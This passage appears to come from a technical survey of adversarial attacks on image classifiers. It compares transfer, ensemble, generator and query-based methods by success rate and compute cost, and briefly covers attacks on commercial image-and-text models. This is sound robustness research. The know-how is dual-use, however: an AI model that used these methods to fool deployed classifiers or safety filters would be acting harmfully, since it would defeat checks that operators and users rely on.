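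He, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, tested whether going further past the surrogate's boundary would fix this. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and let each pixel change by any amount. GreedyFool adds pixels greedily, as JSMA does, and PGD₀ is a version of PGD that limits the number of changed pixels. "Pushed further" means they raised the setting that controls how far the attack goes past the boundary.

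| Attack | Pixels changed | Time per image | Success on surrogate | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 0.11% | 7.05 s | 100% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| GreedyFool, pushed further | 0.67% | 63.12 s | 100% | 15.1% | 26.4% | 11.9% |
| SparseFool | 0.26% | 13.80 s | 99.9% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| SparseFool, pushed further | 0.52% | 8.80 s | 100% | 11.8% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
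| PGD₀ | 0.56% | 62.19 s | 56.5% | 22.0% | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Trained generator | 0.46% | 0.006 s | 61.2% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 46.2% |

Going further past the boundary raised GreedyFool's average transfer rate from 3% to 18%, so stopping early does limit transfer, though going further took nine times the computation. But the last row is for a network that He and colleagues trained in advance to produce sparse perturbations, which transferred far better while changing fewer pixels. Sparse perturbations that transfer do exist on large images, and the greedy attack had mostly picked the wrong pixels or the wrong changes.

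He and colleagues attribute the other attacks' lower transfer rates to overfitting to the surrogate, since those attacks follow its gradient for one image at a time while the generator learned from many images. They tested this by fitting a separate generator to each image. These generators fooled the surrogate more often (87.1%), but the average transfer rate fell from 65% to 44%. This supports their explanation, but 44% is still more than twice GreedyFool's rate, so something else about the generator must also help.

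The generator's attacks didn't always transfer better. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, they transferred 25.9% of the time, compared with 29.1% for GreedyFool when it was pushed further. The team suggests that the two networks' different image sizes may be responsible.

The number of pixels matters more when each can change only slightly. With changes limited to 10 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, the generator's average transfer rate over the same three victims was 85% when it changed 39% of the pixels, 42% when it changed 14%, and 30% when it changed 8%.

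JSMA is a targeted attack, and targeted transfer was close to zero for the existing sparse attacks. With "vulture" as the target class, GreedyFool succeeded on every image on the surrogate but on at most 0.02% of images on any victim. With "bubble" as the target, it succeeded on 99.9% on the surrogate and at most 0.16% on any victim. PGD₀ never produced the label "bubble" on the surrogate, yet VGG-16 gave that label to 6.5% of the PGD₀ images, perhaps because the model misclassifies scattered bright pixels as bubbles.

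These ImageNet tests differ from the smaller ones in how the networks were trained as well as in image size. The surrogates for digits and traffic signs were trained on the victim's answers, which should make their sensitivities more like the victim's, while the ImageNet networks were trained independently. JSMA's transfer rates of 50% or 70% on small images are therefore weak evidence of how well it would transfer between two independently trained networks.

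### Suppressing important features

The second family of attacks looks for saliency inside the network. An image classifier computes its answer in layers, and a middle layer holds thousands of values called features, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced the feature importance-aware attack, FIA, on the idea that different networks rely on similar features of the object itself. It works as follows:

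1. Make N copies of the original image and blank out a random selection of pixels in each.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to every feature in a chosen middle layer.
3. Average the N gradients. The average is the weight of each feature.
4. Multiply each feature of the current image by its weight and add up the products. Change the image in small steps, within the perturbation budget, to make this sum as low as possible.

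In symbols, if hⱼ(x′) is feature j of the altered image and wⱼ is its average gradient, the attack solves

minimise the sum of wⱼ · hⱼ(x′) such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The masking is meant to separate features of the object from quirks of the surrogate. Suppose one feature has gradients of 2, 1, 3 and 2 over four masked copies, and another has 4, −4, 3 and −3. Averaging gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0, although a single gradient might have made the second look twice as important. The attack then weakens features with positive weights, which support the true class, and strengthens those with negative weights, which count against it. For example, if two features have weights of 2 and −1 and values of 3 and 1, their weighted sum is 5. Lowering the first value to 1 and raising the second to 2 reduces the sum to 0.

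FIA computes its weights once, so an attack with N copies and T steps takes N + T backward passes. With 30 copies and ten steps, for example, that is 40 passes. Each covers only part of the network. The first 30 run from the output back to the middle layer, and the other ten run from the middle layer back to the pixels.

Other attacks keep the sum and change the weights. FMAA uses momentum to update them during the attack. If it averages N masked copies at every step, it needs about T · (N + 1) passes, or 310 in the same example. RPA masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels. BFA takes its weights from the intermediate images of an I-FGSM attack and treats positive and negative weights differently. It aims to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models share.

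### Integrated gradients

A single gradient can miss an important input. Suppose a network's score is 2x up to x = 0.5 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall to 0 if x did. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, often a black image, to the actual image:

importance of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line.

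In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1 and the importance is 1. The importance equals the rise in the score from the baseline to the image.

TAIG moves the image in the direction of the integrated gradients. MIG adds momentum, and MuMoDIG uses several baselines and adjusts the paths between them and the image. NAA applies integrated gradients to features inside the network and uses the results as weights, much as FIA does. DANAA is a version of NAA with a curved path. An attack that averages over S points at each of T steps takes S · T backward passes.

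### How well the second family transfers

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested all of these attacks under the conditions it used for gradient attacks. These are average transfer rates over the twelve victims, recalculated from the individual rates because the printed averages for several of the attacks don't match them:

| Attack | Source of the importance scores | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
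| ATA | attention map of the image | 22.0% |
| TAIG | integrated gradients on pixels | 29.0% |
| MI-FGSM | none (plain momentum) | 33.1% |
| FIA | features, randomly masked pixels | 36.2% |
| NAA | features, straight path | 36.9% |
| MIG | integrated gradients with momentum | 43.6% |
| FMAA | FIA's features, weights updated with momentum | 45.8% |
| DANAA | features, curved path | 51.6% |
| RPA | features, randomly masked patches | 57.3% |
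| MuMoDIG | integrated gradients, several paths | 62.5% |
| BFA | features, weights from intermediate images | 68.9% |

Using importance scores doesn't guarantee good transfer. ATA comes closest to using a saliency map in the usual sense, since it is designed to alter a heat map of the regions that most affect the surrogate's output. It did no better than plain I-FGSM, which averages 21.7%. BFA did better, transferring about as well as PGN, which takes 400 backward passes.

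The choice of weights seems to matter much more. RPA follows FIA's method but masks patches instead of single pixels. Its transfer rate is 21 points higher, with the same number of backward passes if both average the same number of copies. DANAA gains almost 15 points over NAA, mainly by changing the path. Wang and colleagues also call FIA's weight matrix crucial and describe the search for better weights as a main line of later work.

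FIA's gains in the benchmark were far smaller than those its inventors reported. They found that it improved on the best transfer attacks of the time by 9.5% on ordinary models and 12.8% on defended ones. In the benchmark, it beat plain momentum by 5.1 points on the seven ordinary networks and by 0.2 on the five defences. It did much better than momentum on VGG-16 (71.2% against 57.9%) but slightly worse on the transformer ViT (12.6% against 14.5%). Features from a convolutional surrogate such as ResNet-50 may matter less to a transformer. The benchmark's settings, including the choice of layer, could also have been poorly suited to FIA.

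TAIG's low score is weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it seems. Wang and colleagues describe TAIG as having no momentum, so I-FGSM is probably the fairer comparison, and TAIG beats it by 7.3 points. When both attacks use momentum, MIG beats MI-FGSM by 10.5 points.

Even that gain may have little to do with importance. The scale-invariant method, SIM, multiplies the image's pixel values by several factors and averages the gradients of the copies, without scoring importance. It transfers at an average rate of 43.5%, compared with 43.6% for MIG, and the two differ by at most 1.2 points on any victim. If MIG's baseline is a black image, the points on its path are also darkened copies of the image, so the two attacks average nearly the same gradients. In that case, MIG turns the average into an importance score by multiplying each entry by the pixel's brightness, which can't flip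 the entry's sign.

DIM, which resizes the image at random and needs only ten backward passes, averages 45.6% in the same benchmark. This is higher than the averages for FIA, NAA, TAIG and MIG, all of which compute extra gradients to find out what is important.

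## Costs paid once: surrogates, ensembles and trained generators

A count of backward passes per image assumes that the attacker already has a surrogate. Getting one, retraining it or training a separate network to produce the perturbations can take far more computation than attacking any single image. If the attacker spends F once and c on each of N images, the average cost per image is

c + F/N.

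With F at ten hours and c close to zero, ten images cost an hour each, while a million cost 0.036 seconds each.

### Training a surrogate on the victim's answers

When Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, they had no surrogate, and the victim returned only labels. They grew a training set from a few images:

1. Send the images to the victim and record its labels.
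2. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
3. Copy each image, and move the copy a small step in a direction to which the surrogate is sensitive.
4. Add the copies to the set and start again.

For an image x that the victim labels y, the copy is

x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)),

where F_y is the surrogate's output for class y and λ is the step size. The gradient is one row of the surrogate's Jacobian. The copies lie where the surrogate's output is changing, so the victim's labels for them help the surrogate to match the victim's decision boundary. When the team chose new images by adding random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

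Each round doubles the set, so the number of queries grows quickly. The team doubled two starting sets six times, one of MNIST digits and one of digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, and then attacked 10,000 test images with FGSM:

| Starting set | Labels from the victim | Surrogate's accuracy | Transfer rate at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST digits | 9,600 | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| 100 drawn digits | 6,400 | 67.0% | 78.7% |

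The second surrogate was 14 points less accurate, but its transfer rate was less than six points lower. Neither surrogate was a good digit classifier by normal standards.

Training the surrogate takes 9,600 queries, or about one per image if the attacker has 10,000 images, and each attack then takes a single backward pass. An attacker with only one image would still need all 9,600. If a query-based attack takes 1,000 queries per image, training a surrogate uses fewer queries in total for ten or more images.

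The method needed more queries for larger images. For a traffic-sign classifier, the team started with 500 or 1,000 images. Six doublings would bring these to 32,000 and 64,000 labels, while the victim was trained on 35,000 images. At ε = 0.3, between 64% and 69% of the examples transferred. The surrogate that started with 500 images did as well as the other two or better, so the extra queries did not raise the transfer rate in this test.

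Extra rounds didn't help much on digits either. They raised the transfer rate by 3% to 9% for perturbations up to 0.3 and slightly lowered it for larger ones. The step size λ mattered more, and changing it takes no extra computation. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the transfer rate at ε = 0.25 from 22.4% to 10.8%.

### Robust surrogates

An attacker who can download a suitable model pays nothing for training, but some downloads make much better surrogates than others. In December 2025, *Defense That Attacks* compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same networks. Four small architectures served as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions. The attack was MIG, which uses integrated gradients with momentum, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the victims' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean better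 transfer:

| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates did better against both kinds of victim, by 6 points against ordinary ones and 35 against robust ones. The robust victims classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly, so not all their errors were due to the attack. Attacks made with ordinary surrogates therefore added fairly few errors.

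Adversarially training the surrogate may help attacks transfer because it stops the model from relying on features that a small perturbation can flip. The model relies instead on sturdier features, such as the shape of an animal's body, which other accurate models also use. An attack on a robust surrogate has to weaken these shared features, while an attack on an ordinary surrogate can succeed by altering a texture that matters only to that model. This would also explain why robust models are so vulnerable to attacks made on each other, since they have fewer other features to use.

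The paper's support for this explanation is weak, consisting of integrated-gradient maps for a few images. In one, the robust network responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary network responds to feathers and background. The transfer results are much stronger evidence, though they come from a single attack.

Robust training takes more computation. The team used free adversarial training, which repeats each batch of images and uses every backward pass to update both the model and the perturbation. With four repeats per batch, one pass through the training set takes about four times as much computation as usual. But the team released its models, so other attackers can use them without training their own.

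### Retraining a surrogate for transfer

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes surrogates that researchers trained or fine-tuned for transfer. The averages here cover nine of its victims (four transformers and five defences) and leave out the convolutional networks, because the benchmark's ensemble tests use those as surrogates.

MI-FGSM has an average success rate of 27.7% on these nine victims with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and 82.2% with DRA. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate until its input gradient points towards more typical images of a class, a direction that depends more on the data than on the network. If the attack used the benchmark's default of ten steps, it took only ten backward passes per image. OPS, the best of the attacks that leave the surrogate unchanged, averages 87.7% on the same victims but takes at least 260 backward passes per image.

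Other kinds of retraining gain less. MTA, which trains a new surrogate so that its adversarial examples fool existing models, averages 33.5%. MA, which fine-tunes the surrogate to agree with a second network, averages 54.6%. BPA also averages 54.6%, without any training, by replacing some derivatives in the backward pass with smoother ones so that less of the gradient is lost before it reaches the pixels.

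### Attacking several models at once

An ensemble attack looks for one perturbation that fools several surrogates. With T surrogates, the attacker usually maximises the average loss,

(1/T) · the sum of L(fᵢ(x′), y) over the T models.

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the models' gradients. Attackers can also average the models' logits or probabilities before computing one loss. Either way, each step takes one backward pass per model, so four models of similar size take four times as long as one. With averaged losses, the attacker can process the models one after another, which reduces memory use but doesn't save time.

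Averaging gradients over several surrogates can also reduce the bias specific to each one, which averaging over nearby images can't do. In the noise model used earlier, averaging 64 gradients from one biased surrogate gives an alignment of 0.67 with the victim, while averaging one gradient from each of 64 surrogates gives 0.89. The second figure assumes that the surrogates' biases are independent, which is unlikely for networks with similar designs and the same training data.

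The benchmark's ensemble tests used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. The nine victims are the same as before:

| Attack | How it uses the models | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 only | 27.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | ResNet-50 only, many nearby images | 43.4% |
| Plain ensemble | equal weights | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | adaptive weights | 52.6% |
| SMER | learned weights | 51.7% |
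| SVRE | corrects for differences between gradients | 51.4% |
| CWA | looks for weaknesses the models share | 43.2% |
| MBA | samples variants of a fine-tuned surrogate | 63.0% |

Over ten steps, the plain ensemble takes 40 backward passes, and it beat VMI-FGSM, which takes about 200 on one network. MEF, a better single-model attack, still beats the ensemble, averaging 69.7% on these victims. It also takes about 200 passes, if it needs as many as its earlier version.

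Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods do better than equal weights, but their own figures hardly support this. Of the four methods that adjust the weights or gradients, only AdaEA beats the plain average, by 0.4 points, and CWA is nine points below it. MBA has a clear lead, but it gets its extra models by fine-tuning a surrogate once and sampling variations of it.

### How transfer grows with the number of surrogates

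Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the 2016 one, went up to 64 surrogates. They attacked 100 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255 over 40 steps, aiming for five target classes, and tested the results on seven other classifiers. The transfer rate roughly followed

α · log T + C,

where α and C depend on the victim and the target class. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points but takes twice as much computation. The team reports a gain of more than 30% against ordinary classifiers. If that means 30 points over the six doublings from 1 to 64, each doubling adds about five. The first needs one more model, and the last needs 32. The pattern also has to stop somewhere, since no rate can exceed 100%.

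They also prove that the gap between the ensemble's result and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that the models are independent draws from one population, and they acknowledge that their ImageNet networks are not.

In these tests, the transfer rate depended on how the attacker combined the gradients. With MI-FGSM, the average gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew, and the transfer rate rose more slowly than with SVRE or CWA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the models' gradients. An average gradient should shrink as the components specific to each model cancel, and MI-FGSM rescales the gradient anyway, so the shrinking alone doesn't indicate a problem. But the difference in transfer is real, and the benchmark found the reverse for CWA. The benchmark used four models and untargeted attacks, so CWA may only be worth using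 with larger ensembles or for targeted attacks.

The same team attacked commercial models that answer questions about images. It used 12 open versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, as surrogates, and moved each image's internal representation towards that of the target class. An attack succeeded if the victim's description mentioned the target. Across six commercial models and five targets, the average success rate was about 45% with a budget of 8/255 and 82% with 16/255. The larger budget makes the change easier to see, and the team says that at 16/255 the task starts to resemble generating a new image.

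Those victims date from 2024, but newer models aren't immune, as the attack on GPT-5.5 in *On Success and Simplicity* showed.

### Trained generators

A generator is a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Training adjusts its weights over many images so that the perturbed images fool a surrogate. After training, the attacker needs only one forward pass per image, without computing gradients, and then clips the output to the perturbation budget.

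A generator may overfit less to the surrogate because one set of weights has to work for every image, as He and colleagues argued for their sparse-attack generator.

The best generator, LTP, averages 64.4% across the benchmark's nine victims. It is trained to push the surrogate's internal features for the altered image as far as possible from those for the original. CDTP, which can learn from paintings or cartoons and then attack photographs, averages 57.2%, and ADA averages 28.3%, about the same as MI-FGSM. LTP's success rate varies widely, from 98.4% on the transformer Visformer to 26.0% on DiffPure. On the adversarially trained network it is 41.1%, barely above the 39.7% for I-FGSM. The benchmark gives neither the generators' training times nor the surrogates they learned from, so these results don't show whether the training was worthwhile.

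### Targeted attacks

Attacks that transfer well when any wrong label will do can fail when the attacker needs a particular one. Wang and colleagues ran several untargeted methods in both settings, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. These are averages over all twelve victims other than the surrogate:

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 90.4% | 33.8% |
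| L2T | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| DeCoWA | 72.9% | 17.4% |
| BSR | 71.9% | 17.2% |
| STM | 70.9% | 10.7% |
| BFA | 68.9% | 2.5% |

The middle four are within four points of each other in untargeted attacks, but their targeted rates range from 10.7% to 53.0%. L2T, which learns at each step which image transformations to combine, also beats every benchmarked method designed for targeted attacks. The OPS figure looks doubtful because it includes 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, where no other attack in the same comparison exceeds 0.2%. The test may have counted any wrong label as a success for OPS.

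The plain four-model ensemble did even worse. Its average on the nine unseen victims fell from 52.2% to 0.3%, despite 30 times as many steps.

In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a targeted attack to use little computation. At each step, it usually shrinks the image or enlarges part of it, by a factor of up to 1.7. It also flips the image or changes its colours, and applies the scaling separately to six blocks. Enlarged pieces keep the original image size, so they don't slow down the surrogate. The attack uses one transformed copy per step and takes 900 steps.

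They built examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on 14 other networks:

| Attack, 900 steps | Average targeted transfer rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.8% | 1.24 s |
| ODI | 58.1% | 5.11 s |
| H-Aug | 68.8% | 5.64 s |
| S4ST | 83.0% | 1.45 s |

The first attack computed as many gradients as S4ST but almost never transferred. Adding the transformations took 0.21 seconds and gained 82 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to scaling. Developers routinely crop and resize images at random during training, so most vision models learn to recognise objects at many sizes. A perturbation that survives rescaling is therefore more likely to work on all of them.

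Averaging ten transformed copies per step took ten times the computation and raised S4ST's transfer rate from 92.3% to 95.8% on convolutional networks and from 73.8% to 83.7% on transformers. An ensemble of surrogates reached 92.5% on the transformers. In a test on four models that handle both images and text, each model had to pick one of six labels for each image. The average targeted success rate rose from 58.2% with one surrogate to 83.8% with the ensemble, although all the surrogates were plain image classifiers.

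Against robust victim models, the choice of surrogate mattered more than the transformations. In a test with ten target classes, S4ST with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled two adversarially trained networks on 18.1% and 28.3% of images. A simpler attack reached 73.4% and 71.8% with a surrogate fine-tuned with DRA on 1.2 million images.

### When a generator pays for itself

Targeted attacks are where a generator could save the most, because the alternative takes hundreds of steps. The number of images at which it breaks even is

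N = extra training time ÷ time saved per image.

M3D, the best targeted generator in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, needs a separate network for each target class. Liu and colleagues measured about ten hours of training per class on one graphics card, or 36,000 seconds. If the trained generator takes no time at all to run, it saves 1.45 seconds per image compared with S4ST, so

N = 36,000 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 24,800 images for each target class.

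With ten hours of training, the generator would take less total time than H-Aug, which needs 5.64 seconds per image, only after about 6,400 images. It would save time over an untargeted ten-step attack, which takes a hundredth of a second per image, only after 3.6 million.

The number of target classes can affect the total compute as much as the number of images. An attacker who wants to be able to target any of 1,000 classes would need 10,000 hours of training, more than a year on one card, before making the first example, whereas S4ST can target any class without this training.

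S4ST also needs one-off tuning, which took 2 hours and 15 minutes (8,100 seconds). Including this time lowers the break-even point to about 19,200 images if the attacker targets only one class. The effect is much smaller with many classes, because S4ST is tuned only once while M3D must be trained for each class.

These sums don't account for the attacks' different success rates. In the test with ten target classes, S4ST averaged 77.7% over 15 victims and M3D averaged 63.8%. S4ST therefore takes 1.45 ÷ 0.777 = 1.87 seconds per successful transfer. Excluding the tuning time, M3D needs about 30,200 images per class to match that.

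### Reporting the full cost

Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report how much computation their attacks need, though their own benchmark gives no running times. For attacks that require one-off computation, readers need the time per image, the training time and hardware, the number of surrogates, the number of queries used to train them, and whether the attacker must repeat the training for each target class. They can then work out whether the one-off computation saves time overall for the number of images they have in mind.

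Smaller choices can distort the transfer rates. Many studies test perturbed images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image before testing it. They also recommend using the current public ResNet weights, which are more robust than the older ones.

A count of backward passes per image also leaves out the training data an attack needs. M3D was trained on 50,000 images, and Liu and colleagues list it among eight attacks trained on the same dataset as the victim models. Someone attacking an unknown commercial system may not have such data. Liu and colleagues also report that all twelve attacks they compared with S4ST had used victim models to tune their settings. In a real attack, that tuning would take queries, which the count also leaves out.

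## Attacks that query the victim model

An attacker without a surrogate can query the victim model and use its outputs. A score-based attack uses the score or probability that the victim returns for each class, while a decision-based (or label-only) attack uses only the predicted label. Both use queries instead of backward passes. Attacking one image can take from one query to several million, depending on what the victim returns and how the attack searches.

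### Finite differences and ZOO

To estimate how the loss L responds to one pixel value, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two answers:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) ÷ 2h

Here eᵢ is a change to value i alone. Each derivative takes two queries. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and ten-step PGD would take more than five million.

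*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) minimises the same kind of objective as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Each round uses 256 queries to estimate derivatives for 128 randomly chosen values, rather than the full gradient, and updates only those values. On large images, the attack searches for a 32 by 32 colour perturbation and enlarges it to fit, which leaves 3,072 values to optimise instead of 268,203.

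Against Inception-v3, ZOO ran for up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. In untargeted attacks, it fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images, with an average L2 distance of 1.20. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack fooled it on all 150, with an average distance of 0.37.

A harder, targeted attack made the model classify an image of a bagel as a "grand piano". The attack enlarged the search space in stages, to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, and sampled more often from regions where the perturbation was already large. It first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it never succeeded.

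Chen and colleagues also compared ZOO with transfer from a surrogate trained on labels from the victim model. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on every image, while FGSM examples from the surrogate transferred 76.1% of the time. In targeted attacks, the rates were 96.8% for ZOO and 11.5% for the surrogate. But ZOO could use 256,000 queries in one run on one image, and it made up to nine runs per image. The surrogate needed about 4,800 labels in total, if each of its five training rounds doubled an initial set of 150 images.

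### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured the loss along random directions that change every pixel at once. Their method, NES (natural evolutionary strategies), draws n random directions u and computes

∇L ≈ (1 ÷ 2nσ) · the sum of (L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) · uᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the trial changes. The attack then takes ordinary PGD steps with this estimate.

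Under an L∞ budget, random directions have an advantage over measuring individual pixels. Suppose all the gradient's entries are the same size and the attacker can make only 1% of the queries needed for a full gradient. If the attacker measures 1% of the pixels and moves only those, the loss rises by 1% of the possible amount. With random directions, the estimate has an alignment of about √0.01 = 0.1 with the true gradient, which gets the sign right for only about 54% of the pixels. But the attacker can move every pixel by the full budget, so the loss rises by about 54% − 46% = 8% of the possible amount. Under an L2 budget this advantage disappears, because the attacker can use the whole budget on the measured pixels.

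Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, giving the attacker different amounts of information:

| What the victim returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows cover 1,000 images and the last covers 100. When the victim returns only the top score, the attacker can't see the target class's score unless that class ranks first. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and moves it towards the original image while keeping the target class first. When the victim returns only labels, the attack adds noise to many copies of the image and uses the share that keep the target label as a substitute for the score, so each score takes many queries.

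The same team used the second version for a targeted attack on Google's commercial image classifier, which returned scores for only the top few classes.

### Square Attack

Gradient estimates aren't necessary if the attacker can simply try changes and keep those that work. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did this with random squares. The L∞ version works as follows:

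1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering each colour by the full budget.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original.
3. Query the victim. Keep the change if the true label's lead over the best wrong label has shrunk.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes.

Squares suit networks that scan an image with small square filters. A 3 by 3 filter fits entirely inside a 6 by 6 square of changed pixels in 16 positions, but inside a 3 by 12 strip of the same area in only 10. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping them into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour within each square reduced it further to 73.

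The team ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries each:

| Victim | Success, L∞ 0.05 | Mean / median queries | Success, L2 5 | Mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 197 / 24 | 92.9% | 1,100 / 385 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 / 11 | 99.3% | 616 / 170 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 31 / 1 | 99.2% | 377 / 109 |

The L2 budget of 5 is much tighter. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 19.4, almost four times the budget.

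The query counts cover only successful attacks, which can make a weaker attack look more efficient. In L2 attacks on Inception-v3, SimBA, an earlier attack, averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

A median of one query on VGG-16 means that the initial random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fooled a VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time, with a larger budget of 16/255. The two tests used different images and may have used different versions of the network, but random stripes would be a useful baseline for transfer attacks.

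### Walking along the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns nothing from small changes to the original image, because the label changes only at the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) present in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts across that boundary. Its starting point is either an image that the victim model already misclassifies, such as random noise, or a photograph of the target class. It then moves this image closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

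In each trial, the attack first takes a random sideways step that keeps its distance from the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It undoes any move that brings back the right label. When the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the label wrong, so the attack shortens its steps if far fewer do.

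On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes on average over 20 images. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each. In a larger test on 250 images, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, between DeepFool's 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and Carlini and Wagner's 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. An attacker who saw only the model's output labels could find perturbations about as small as a white-box attacker's, but had to run the model far more often. Brendel and colleagues note that the attack needs far fewer queries if it stops once the perturbation is too small to see.

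The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed trial. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of failures as well as successes. Each round of their attack has three stages:

1. Find the boundary by binary search along the line between the current adversarial image and the original.
2. Query B points a short distance from there in random directions. Add up the directions that give a wrong label, subtract those that give the right one, and divide by B.
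3. Step in the resulting direction, which points away from the boundary on the wrong side, and start again.

The first round uses 100 random points, and later rounds use more. In two dimensions, suppose the wrong label lies to the right and the attacker tries up-right, down-right, up-left and down-left. The first two count positively and the last two negatively, so the vertical parts cancel and the sum points right.

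These are the median L2 distances for 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 as the victim:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The targeted attacks are much slower partly because they start from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, which may lead the search to a poor local minimum.

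### Label-only attacks in 2025

Another family of attacks searches for the direction from the original image in which the label changes at the shortest distance. Measuring that distance for one direction takes a binary search, which needs ten queries to narrow an interval about a thousandfold. Sign-OPT, an attack from 2020, often avoids this search when comparing a new direction with the current one. It takes the distance at which the label changes along the current direction and sends a single query at that distance along the new one. If the label is wrong there, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

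The single query gives only the sign of the difference. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, work out how much accuracy this loses. With q perpendicular random directions in an image of d values, the estimate's average squared alignment with the true gradient is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1) ÷ d.

With full measurements of f, the squared alignment would be q/d, so using only the signs keeps about 64% of it with perhaps a tenth of the queries.

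Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient at a point ahead of the current direction, where its past steps are leading. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean L2 distances for attacks that use no surrogate:

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Same, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
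|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

On Inception-v4, a distance of 46.60 corresponds to a typical pixel change of 23 on the 0–255 scale, while 3.66 corresponds to a change of less than 2.

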